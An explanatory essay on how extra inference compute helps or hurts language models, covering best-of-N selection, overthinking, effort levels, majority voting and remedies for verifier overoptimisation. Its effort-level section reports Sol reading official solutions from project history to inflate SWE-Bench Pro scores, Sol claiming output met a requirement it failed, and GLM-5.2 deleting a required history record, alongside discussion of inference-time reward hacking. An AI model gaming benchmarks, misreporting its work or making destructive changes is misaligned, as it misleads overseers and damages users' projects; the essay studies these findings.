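| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.2 | 9.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16.0 | 12.7 |
| HealthBench | 15.7 | 12.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 12.4 | 8.4 |
| FrontierMath | 7.5 | 5.3 |

Feedback had a statistically significant effect on eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. The models had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam, so the feedback was their only outside evidence. On that benchmark, the models kept finding new correct answers for 12 or 13 submissions, whereas on FrontierMath and HealthBench nearly all the gain came within the first three.

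With feedback, the model has a nearly perfect verifier. On Humanity's Last Exam, the verifier was another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which compared each answer with the official one. McFadyen and colleagues checked its judgments against two stronger models and found that it had accepted one of 2,186 wrong answers and rejected 22 of 184 right ones. With so few false positives, guessing again carries almost no risk.

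Chatbot users seldom have the official answer to a question of this kind, so the condition without feedback is closer to ordinary use. However, those users would gain less than the 9.3 points.

### Curves that cannot fall

The study's curves plot each run's best submission so far. A run with a wrong answer, then a right one, then another wrong one counts as a success from the second submission onwards. The curves therefore cannot go down, even if the models keep making their answers worse.

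Suppose 50 of 100 runs start with a right answer. By the last submission, 12 of the wrong answers have become right and 15 of the right ones have become wrong. The study's curve rises from 50 to 62, but a user who takes the last answer from each run gets 47 right.

With feedback, this rule is fair because the run stops at the first correct answer and the user can keep it. Without feedback, somebody still has to pick the right submission. McFadyen and colleagues therefore also tested counting the first or last submission instead, which they say is arguably closer to real use. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models reached a correct answer and then moved away from it. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept their correct answers. That result can only refer to the last submission, because the best one beat the first by 12.7 points. In terms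 of repairs and new mistakes, s was close to zero for software and well above zero for health advice.

The researchers give no figures for these drops, and the drop on HealthBench may be partly due to marking errors. The differences between GPT-4o-mini's marks and the consensus of the two stronger models had a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. If a run contains three equally good answers and the errors are independent, the highest of the three marks will be about 0.2 too high on average, so the last answer will look worse than the best one even though the quality hasn't changed. Symmetric errors cancel out in an average mark but not in the highest mark of each run, so McFadyen and colleagues' argument that the errors cancel out because they are symmetric does not rule out this effect.

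The study is therefore strong evidence that longer runs reach more correct answers, but much weaker evidence that the final answer a user receives keeps improving. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the difference on some benchmarks.

### Do long answers fail because they are long?

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey of research on reasoning models, reports that wrong answers often come with longer chains of thought than right ones. Hard questions can cause both the length and the errors, so this pattern doesn't show that shorter reasoning would have made the wrong answers right.

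Suppose a model spends 2,000 tokens on each easy question and gets 90% right, and spends 10,000 on each hard question and gets 40% right. With 100 questions of each kind, its right answers average about 4,500 tokens and its wrong ones about 8,900. The wrong answers are about twice as long on average, but cutting the reasoning short might well lower accuracy on the hard questions even further.

In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Eliassi-Rad (2026) varied the size of arithmetic and algorithmic problems. As the problems grew, the chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially, while output length grew as a power of problem size. A chart of accuracy against output length from such data would slope downwards even if every additional token helped.

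To separate the two causes, researchers have to hold the question fixed and change only the amount of reasoning.

### Losing an answer that was right

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, cut off chains of thought after each step and made the model answer immediately. They tested mainly five models that reason about images, on six benchmarks. They called it "harmful overthinking" when a model gave the correct answer at some point but a wrong one at the end.

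Models often reached a correct answer, kept reasoning and ended with a wrong one. Stopping each model at its first correct answer would have raised scores by nearly ten points on average, compared with letting the models decide when to stop. On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, the model R1-VL scored 26.2% with no reasoning, 52.8% with its normal reasoning and 68.5% with this ideal stopping point. Caldarella and colleagues found the same problem in text-only models on contest mathematics and science questions.

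The difficulty of the questions cannot explain these losses, because the model had the right answer to the same question earlier in the same run. But choosing the ideal stopping point requires already knowing the answer, and stopping there can never do worse than normal reasoning. As with coverage, each step gives the model another chance to be right once. A model that switches at random between two answers will often be right at some step and wrong at the end, even if its chance of being right never changes.

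Caldarella and colleagues reply that random wavering should show up most in multiple-choice questions, where a guess is more likely to be right. They found harmful overthinking in 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of free-form ones. This is a reasonable argument that guessing alone doesn't explain the effect, though free-form questions may also be harder, or easier to misread. R1-VL's results on MathVerse show that a model can lose many right answers by reasoning and still double its score, because it gains far more.

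*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) uses repeated answers at each step of a model's reasoning to estimate its chance of being right at that point. Averaged over the benchmarks, this chance ended between 5.6 and 13.4 percentage points below its peak for six models. Most later steps changed nothing. The loss was under two points on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and 17 points on GPQA, the set of difficult science questions. The loss may be smaller in mathematics because a model can check a calculation by repeating it, but going over a half-remembered chemistry fact again doesn't make it clearer. Part of the measured loss may again come from treating the highest of many noisy estimates as the peak.

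*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks on which models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. Some were simple counting questions padded with irrelevant details, which models increasingly tried to use as their reasoning grew longer. The tasks show that longer reasoning can cause errors on easy questions, but not how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers designed them to bring out the decline.

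In *Does Thinking More Always Help?*, Ghosal and colleagues extended models' reasoning with prompts such as "Wait" when the models were about to finish. Accuracy rose and then fell. The question again stayed the same, so its difficulty can't explain the fall. But a prompt to wait also implies that something is wrong, which will sometimes lead a model to abandon a correct answer. The prompts may also extend the reasoning beyond any length at which training rewarded the model for reasoning well.

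### Effort settings on current models

Many current models let the user choose an effort level, such as low, medium or high. Testing at these levels is fairer, because developers train models to work at them.

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* that developers create effort levels in different ways. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with penalties for exceeding a token budget, while Thinking Machines trained Inkling with a penalty on every token. Such training teaches a model to be brief or thorough on request, but Sun and colleagues note that it doesn't guarantee that a higher level will do at least as well as a lower one on any particular question.

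They tested eight models on contest mathematics, science questions and two kinds of software tasks. The table shows accuracy in per cent for five of the models, at the lowest level with reasoning and the highest level tested:

| Model | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7 → 96.7 | 81.8 → 90.0 | 49.4 → 70.8 | 47.7 → 56.8 |
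| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.7 → 97.0 | 86.1 → 89.8 | 65.2 → 74.2 | 50.0 → 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.7 → 99.7 | 91.0 → 93.1 | 76.4 → 82.0 | 59.1 → 59.1 |
| Inkling | 77.7 → 94.3 | 65.3 → 87.9 | 31.5 → 37.1 | 25.0 → 54.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.7 → 90.7 | 84.2 → 94.3 | 77.5 → 73.0 | 54.5 → 70.5 |

Most of these differences are gains, and the gains on mathematics and science are large. Seven of the eight models did better on the AIME at their highest level than at their lowest. The eighth, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fell from 96.3% to 95.3%. Results on the software tasks were less consistent. On the corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 solved three fewer tasks at its highest level than at its lowest, and GLM-5.2 solved five fewer. With only 44 tasks and one run of each, differences of this size can easily be due to chance.

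The same caution applies to individual tasks. When Sun and colleagues raised Sol's effort from high to extra high on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before. Such losses can occur by chance even if longer thinking does no harm. If a model has a 70% chance of solving a task at both levels, it will succeed at the lower one and fail at the higher one 21% of the time. In a follow-up with four runs per task, the losses occurred about as often as chance would predict. However, Sun and colleagues also cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a large comparison of AI agents in which higher effort lowered accuracy in most runs, so whether higher effort harms agents remains unsettled.

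The table uses a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro because each task's files in the original include the project's history, where an agent can sometimes find the official solution. On the original, Sol read that solution in 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra high effort, and its success rate rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol solved 59.1% of the tasks at both levels. The extra compute had raised the original score by making Sol better at finding official solutions, which the benchmark could not distinguish from better programming.

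At higher effort, agents also spent more time checking their own work, but this didn't help much when the checks tested the wrong thing. In one Terminal-Bench task about designing DNA sequences, Sol reported in its most thorough run that its output met a numerical requirement, but the output failed the official test. Sol's low-effort run passed. In another task, which was to clean up a code repository, GLM-5.2 checked more at maximum effort but also rewrote the project's history, deleting a record that the task required it to keep.

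### When the missing information is in a picture

Some tests on images show that extra reasoning helps little when the model has misread the evidence. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 visual puzzles on which people do far better than any model. Raising GPT-5.5's effort from none to extra high multiplied the cost per puzzle almost a hundredfold and raised accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6%, or from two puzzles to nine. Anthropic's Fable 5 was no more accurate at 31 times the cost. The models had plenty of reasoning steps but got the wrong details from the image, which more reasoning cannot correct.

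*CaveBench* (2026) found a decline in accuracy at higher effort on six-step questions about images of physical experiments. On the same 200 questions, higher effort raised Sol's accuracy from 59.5% to 74.0% but cut Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%, or from 31 correct answers to 16. Gemini's decline is probably more than chance, and the difficulty of the questions cannot explain it. The paper suggests that a model at higher effort may notice more details but misinterpret them, then build on those errors.

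Even Sol did not improve on every experiment. Its score rose from four out of ten to ten on swinging pendulums, but fell from seven to five on a test that shows stress in transparent materials. Ten questions are too few to establish a decline on one experiment, but Sol and Gemini had opposite results, so it is hard to defend a general rule that more reasoning helps or hurts. The outcome depends on how good the model's judgement already is.

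### Majority voting

A majority vote among separate runs uses the model's consistency as the verifier, so the model doesn't have to judge whether any one answer is good. The vote produces a false positive when the model gives a wrong answer more often than the right one.

With three votes, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are. If each vote is right with probability 0.6, that is

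0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

so voting turns 60% into about 65%. If each vote is right with probability 0.4 and all the wrong votes agree, the same formula turns 40% into about 35%. In an exam with equal numbers of both kinds of question, three votes have no effect on the average.

Two additional votes can change the result only if the earlier votes were one apart. Going from 2k − 1 votes to 2k + 1 therefore changes accuracy by

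(2p − 1) × C(2k − 1, k) × (p(1 − p))^k

where p is the chance that one vote is right and C(2k − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 2k − 1 earlier votes. The first factor is positive for questions above 50% and negative for those below. The last factor shrinks as votes are added, but it shrinks most slowly for questions close to 50%, which therefore dominate the average in the end.

This explains why the exam with 70% and 40% questions peaked at about eleven votes. Accuracy on the easy questions rises quickly and soon levels off, while accuracy on the hard ones, which are closer to 50%, falls more slowly and keeps falling. If instead half the questions have a 55% chance per vote and the other half 30%, average accuracy falls from 42.5% with one vote to about 35% with 17, then rises towards 50%. Someone who didn't know the mix of questions couldn't predict either curve from its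 first few votes.

Chen and colleagues, in *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024), found that accuracy on several language tasks rose and then fell as they added votes. They attributed this to the mix of easy and hard questions.

Voting requires a model to be right more than 50% of the time only when its wrong answers are all the same. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and six different wrong answers 10% of the time each, the right answer is the most common one, and with enough votes it almost always wins. Voting therefore works well against scattered arithmetic errors, but it fails when one misreading of the question leads most runs to the same wrong answer.

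## Can results be kept from getting worse?

A system can keep extra compute from making its results worse by leaving it unused. If best-of-N accuracy peaks at 20 samples, a system that always stops at 20 performs the same with a budget of 10,000. The peak is hard to find because it varies between questions and the verifier's scores keep rising past it. Other remedies improve the verifier or the generator, or change how the system selects an answer so that a larger pool of candidates doesn't favour the verifier's worst mistakes.

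### Estimating when to stop

When right and wrong answers compete, the turnover point depends on the average and spread of each group's scores. A system can't measure these directly if it doesn't know which answers are right, but Yano and colleagues estimate them from the scores alone. They fit two overlapping bell curves to the scores so far, assume that the curve with the higher average describes the correct answers, and put both averages and spreads into the turnover formula. The system stops sampling if it has drawn at least 32 samples, the lower-scoring group has the wider spread, and the estimated turnover is no later than the current sample.

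The table shows accuracy with a budget of 8,192 samples per problem, first for all problems and then for those on which ordinary best-of-N declines:

| Reward model | All problems, no stopping | All problems, with stopping | Declining problems, no stopping | Declining problems, with stopping | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
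| Skywork, 4 billion | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Allen AI, 8 billion | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

The stopping rule saves a fifth to a third of the samples while barely lowering average accuracy, but it only reduces the decline and doesn't prevent it. With the smallest reward model, accuracy on the declining problems peaks at 16.3% with a budget of 256 samples. The stopping rule achieves about half that accuracy with the full budget. One likely reason is that the formula often places the turnover well after the best budget.

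The rule can fail when wrong answers score higher on average than correct ones. If the wrong answers' scores also vary more, the lower-scoring group has the narrower spread, so the rule never stops the search and the system does exactly as badly as ordinary best-of-N.

The rule does harm when wrong answers score higher on average but correct answers' scores vary more. As samples are added, accuracy then falls at first and recovers later, when the best correct answers begin to outscore the wrong ones. Suppose the right and wrong answers in the earlier Gaussian example swap score distributions. Accuracy drops from 50% with one sample to about 29% with 10 to 20, and has recovered to only about 35% when the rule stops at 259 samples. Ordinary best-of-N would return to 50% after roughly 4,000 samples and keep improving.

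This harmful case is rare in the data. Wrong answers had the higher average in 11% of cases, but both the higher average and the narrower spread in only 1.4%. Yano and colleagues suggest stopping only if the two averages are at least one point apart. That cuts the harmful cases to 0.4%, but it also lowers the share of cases in which stopping can help from 71% to 57%.

### Tuning on known answers

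Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use labelled data instead. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a set of answers with proxy scores and true scores, and looks for the selection strength that gives the highest expected true score. They call this strength the hacking threshold.

In ordinary best-of-N, the strength of selection is N. HedgeTune can also tune "soft" best-of-N, which picks each candidate with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score). If two candidates score 8 and 6, soft best-of-N is equally likely to pick either when λ = 0, picks the higher-scoring one 88% of the time when λ = 1, and picks it almost always when λ is very large. A low λ limits the damage when the highest score is often wrong.

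Khalaf and colleagues also offer a theorem that would make tuning easy: as selection gets stronger, expected true quality either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. They state this for any bounded measure of quality, which is too general. The theorem holds for best-of-N if average quality changes direction at most once as the verifier's score rises, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose that, in a verifier's ranking, the bottom 50% of answers are wrong, the next 40% are correct, the next 9.9% are wrong, and the top 0.1% are correct. The accuracy of best-of-N rises from 40% with one sample to 61% with three, falls to 5% with about 45, and then climbs to 63% with 1,000 and 99% with 5,000. A search for a single turning point could settle on three samples and miss the later rise.

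HedgeTune's setting also suits only the mix of questions it was tuned on. In the earlier example with a penalty for wrong programs, doubling the number of hard questions cut the best number of attempts from eight to three. Someone who tunes a system on school mathematics therefore has little reason to trust the same setting for research problems.

### Limiting how much selection can favour rare answers

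Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, let the system draw as many samples as it likes but penalise it for relying on answers that the model rarely gives. Suppose a selection rule returns only correct answers, in the proportions in which the model produces them. If the model is right 1% of the time, the rule makes each correct answer 100 times as likely as before. Let C be the average of this factor over the returned answers, here 100. (Huang and colleagues call C a coverage coefficient, but it is not coverage in the sense of pass@N.)

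Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, aims for a high average proxy score minus a penalty proportional to C. Mathematically, the best compromise multiplies each answer's usual probability by

(score − cutoff) / β

or by zero if the score is below the cutoff. Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and the cutoff takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 1. The method approximates this by rejection sampling.

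For example, suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct and score 0.8. Nearly all the rest are wrong and score 0.2, but one answer in 1,000 is wrong and scores 1 because of a fault in the verifier. Best-of-N returns a correct answer 88% of the time with 10 samples, 37% with 1,000 and almost never with 10,000. With β = 0.1, the pessimistic rule returns correct answers about five times as often as the model produces them, and wrong answers that score 1 about seven times as often. Since those wrong answers are only 0.1% of the model's output, they stay below 1% of the answers returned, and accuracy is about 99%.

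Huang and colleagues prove that their method is "scaling-monotonic", meaning that overoptimisation cannot continue beyond a point that depends on β, however large N grows. Further samples only bring the system closer to the same fixed set of probabilities, so results can't decline endlessly, but they won't necessarily keep improving.

It also doesn't guarantee that the final accuracy is good. With β = 0.0002 in the example, the cutoff is 0.8, so the rule ends up returning only faulty answers. With a very large β, the probabilities barely change and accuracy stays near 20%. Choosing β well requires some idea of how large the verifier's errors can be.

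The achievable level also depends on how often the model produces good answers. Let E be the reward model's mean squared error on the model's usual answers. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method, however much compute it uses, there are cases in which true quality falls short of the target by at least

¼ × √(C × E)

For example, suppose 1% of a model's answers are correct and get full marks, another 1% are wrong and also get full marks, and the rest are wrong and get zero. The reward model scores 99% of the answers correctly, and E is only 0.01. With C = 100, the formula gives a shortfall of at least 0.25 in the worst case. Here the shortfall is 0.5, because a method that uses only these scores can do no better than pick at random among the answers with full marks. If 20% of the model's answers were correct and the reward model still wrongly gave full marks to 1% of all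 answers, a random pick among those with full marks would be correct 95% of the time.

In tests on GSM8K with several generators, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell. The pessimistic rule's accuracy did not fall, and it sometimes reached a higher level than best-of-N's.

### Caution about unfamiliar answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue that this rule is too conservative because it penalises all unusual answers alike. They say it has trouble beating best-of-N when N is ideal. Their alternative, caution, reverses a technique called curiosity, which rewards a learning program for exploring situations it predicts badly. Caution subtracts points for answers that are unfamiliar to a predictor. Block also worked on the earlier paper.

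Caution uses the numbers that one layer of the reward model produces when it processes an answer. A small second network learns to predict these numbers from the language model's ordinary answers to the GSM8K training questions. For each new candidate, Caution subtracts a multiple of the second network's prediction error from the reward model's score, then returns the candidate with the highest result. It needs no correct solutions and adds about as much computation per candidate as the reward model uses.

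Yu and colleagues tested this with answers from Llama 3.2 3B and budgets of up to 512 samples. Each entry gives the highest accuracy at any budget, followed by the accuracy with 512 samples:

| Benchmark | Best-of-N with reward model | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
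| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, ordinary best-of-N loses almost eight points after its peak, while caution loses only 1.5. Yu and colleagues describe the curve with caution as rising throughout, which doesn't quite fit that drop, though part of it may be noise in the measured peak. On BigBench-Hard, which is unlike the predictor's training data, caution combined with the reward model still loses 7.5 points.

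The last column shows results for a system that ignores the reward model's score and returns the most familiar-looking answer. It does better than the combination on both harder benchmarks, so including the reward model's score made results worse there. In one example from the paper, the reward model gave a high score to a long, wrong solution that lacked the required final line, while caution ranked a short, correct solution in the right format higher. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recognising the expected format rather than sound reasoning.

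More accurate predictors also worked less well. Larger predictors had about half the prediction error of smaller ones, but they reached at most 80.2% with 512 samples, while the smaller ones reached at least 81.3%. Yu and colleagues explain that a predictor that is too good also predicts unusual answers well, and so no longer detects them.

Caution compares an answer with the model's ordinary answers to many questions, whereas Huang and colleagues' rule compares it with other answers to the same question. Caution may therefore not penalise a rare correct answer in a familiar style, but it will penalise an original argument that looks unlike anything in the training data, even if the argument is right. Neither method helps much with a mistake that the model makes often and in its usual style.

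### Improving the verifier

A better verifier raises the ceiling itself. On the earlier hard question, which the model gets right 1% of the time, the ceiling was 15% with a verifier that passes 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If the false-positive rate falls to 0.5%, the ceiling becomes

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.005 × 0.99) ≈ 0.65

or 65%. The search also takes longer, 72 attempts on average instead of 17, because fewer wrong answers end it early.

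A system can reduce false positives by spending compute on checking as well as on generating. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao et al., 2025), a language model checks each candidate many times. Suppose an answer must pass two checks by the original verifier, and their errors are independent. The two checks together pass 81% of correct answers and 0.25% of wrong ones, which raises the ceiling from 15% to 77%. The second check adds little compute because only about 6% of candidates reach it. Most of the extra compute goes to generation, because the system now needs 95 attempts on average to produce an answer that passes both checks.

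The gain almost disappears if the verifier repeats its errors. Suppose 4% of wrong answers pass every time and the other false positives are random. Slightly more than 4% of wrong answers still pass two checks, and the ceiling rises only to 17%. A third check lowers the ceiling again, because it rejects more correct answers without catching the wrong ones that always pass.

Different verifiers are less likely to make the same mistakes. Weaver, a system from 2025, combines many weak verifiers and gives more weight to those it estimates to be more reliable. Adding a second verifier to the example shows why this can work. The odds that an answer is correct start at 1 to 99, and a pass from the first verifier multiplies them by 0.9/0.05, or 18. Suppose the second verifier's errors are independent of the first one's, and it passes 70% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Its pass multiplies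 the odds by 7, and its rejection divides them by 3. An answer that passes both is correct 56% of the time, while one that passes only the first is correct about 6% of the time.

If at least three verifiers make independent errors, how often they agree can show how reliable each one is, even without labelled answers. But if two of them overrate long answers, their agreement makes them look more reliable than they are.

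A system can also hold back one test for the final choice. A long search tends to find candidates whose mistakes its own tests miss, but it can't adapt to a test it never uses. Even with the held-back test, the system can choose only among the finalists. In the earlier example, one candidate in 1,000 triggered a fault and scored 100. Among 10,000 candidates, about ten would do so, filling most or all of a list of the top ten. A safer list would contain the winners among the first 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidates, since the first two winners are probably free of the fault. If the system searches again whenever its choice fails the held-back test, that test gradually becomes part of the search too.

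### Practising on invented problems

*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) uses the compute to improve the generator. The system trains a language model for a single programming problem, so the extra compute is both test-time and training compute, as in AlphaProof. One version of Qwen3-8B, the proposer, invents practice problems related to the target problem, and another, the solver, tries to solve them.

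The proposer also writes a program that solves each practice problem. Running this program on a set of inputs gives the expected outputs, so the system can mark the solver's attempts without having to judge any answer to the target problem. The solver earns a reward when it passes all the tests. If it succeeds in a share s of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

1 − 2 × |s − 0.5|

which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time and zero when it always or never succeeds. One target problem asked for the greatest common divisor of certain groups of K numbers. A practice problem for it asked for the largest whole number that divides at least K members of a list.

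Yoshiyama and colleagues tested the methods on 28 contest problems that the untrained model solved in about 27% of attempts on average. Each method submitted eight programs per problem, a verifier rejected some of them, and the score was the share of the remaining programs that were correct. The researchers varied the verifier in seven steps, from one that accepted every program to the full official tests.

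With no verifier, self-play raised the share of correct programs by 35 percentage points. Its score was nearly the same however strong the verifier was, while the scores of rejection sampling, majority voting and a method that improves the prompt fell as the verifier weakened. Most of the gain came in the first 10 of 50 training steps. Results then stayed roughly level, so on average further training did no clear harm through step 50.

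Self-play made over 19,000 practice attempts per target problem, which used far more compute than eight samples. Giving the other methods more compute did not remove their dependence on the verifier. The scoring rule also favoured self-play when the verifier was strict. If the verifier rejected all eight programs, a method that works in steps kept its score from an earlier step, while rejection sampling got zero. The scoring rule can't explain the result without a verifier, because no programs were rejected there.

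Self-play brought almost no improvement on the nine problems that the untrained model solved in 10% of attempts or fewer. When the correct program was the model's most common answer, majority voting did slightly better than self-play, but self-play did better when the correct program was only the second or third most common. Self-play therefore makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve some of the time. Self-play needs practice problems that a computer can mark, which are much harder to invent for medical advice than for programming.

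### Information the system does not have

Suppose two users ask for the median program with the same words and the same three tests, all on lists of odd length. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, the first user wants 2.5, while the second wants 2 because the output must be a value in the list. If the system returns the first user's program with probability q and the second user's program otherwise, it satisfies them with probabilities q and 1 − q, which average 50% for any q.

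More samples, a stopping rule, a penalty on unusual answers or a thousand practice problems could change q but not the average, because neither the generator nor the verifier depends on which user is asking. The same reasoning explains why no method could do better than 50% when equal numbers of right and wrong answers got full marks.

The missing information comes from labelled answers in HedgeTune, and from whoever wrote the test when a test is held back. Compute can help to find out what to ask. The system could run its candidate programs on many inputs, find that they give different outputs for 1, 2, 3, 4, and ask the user which output is right, so that one reply would settle the matter. For a medical recommendation or a large software project, the missing information may be whether the patient recovers or whether other people can still maintain the code in three years. The system can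 try to predict these outcomes but can't observe them before it has to answer.
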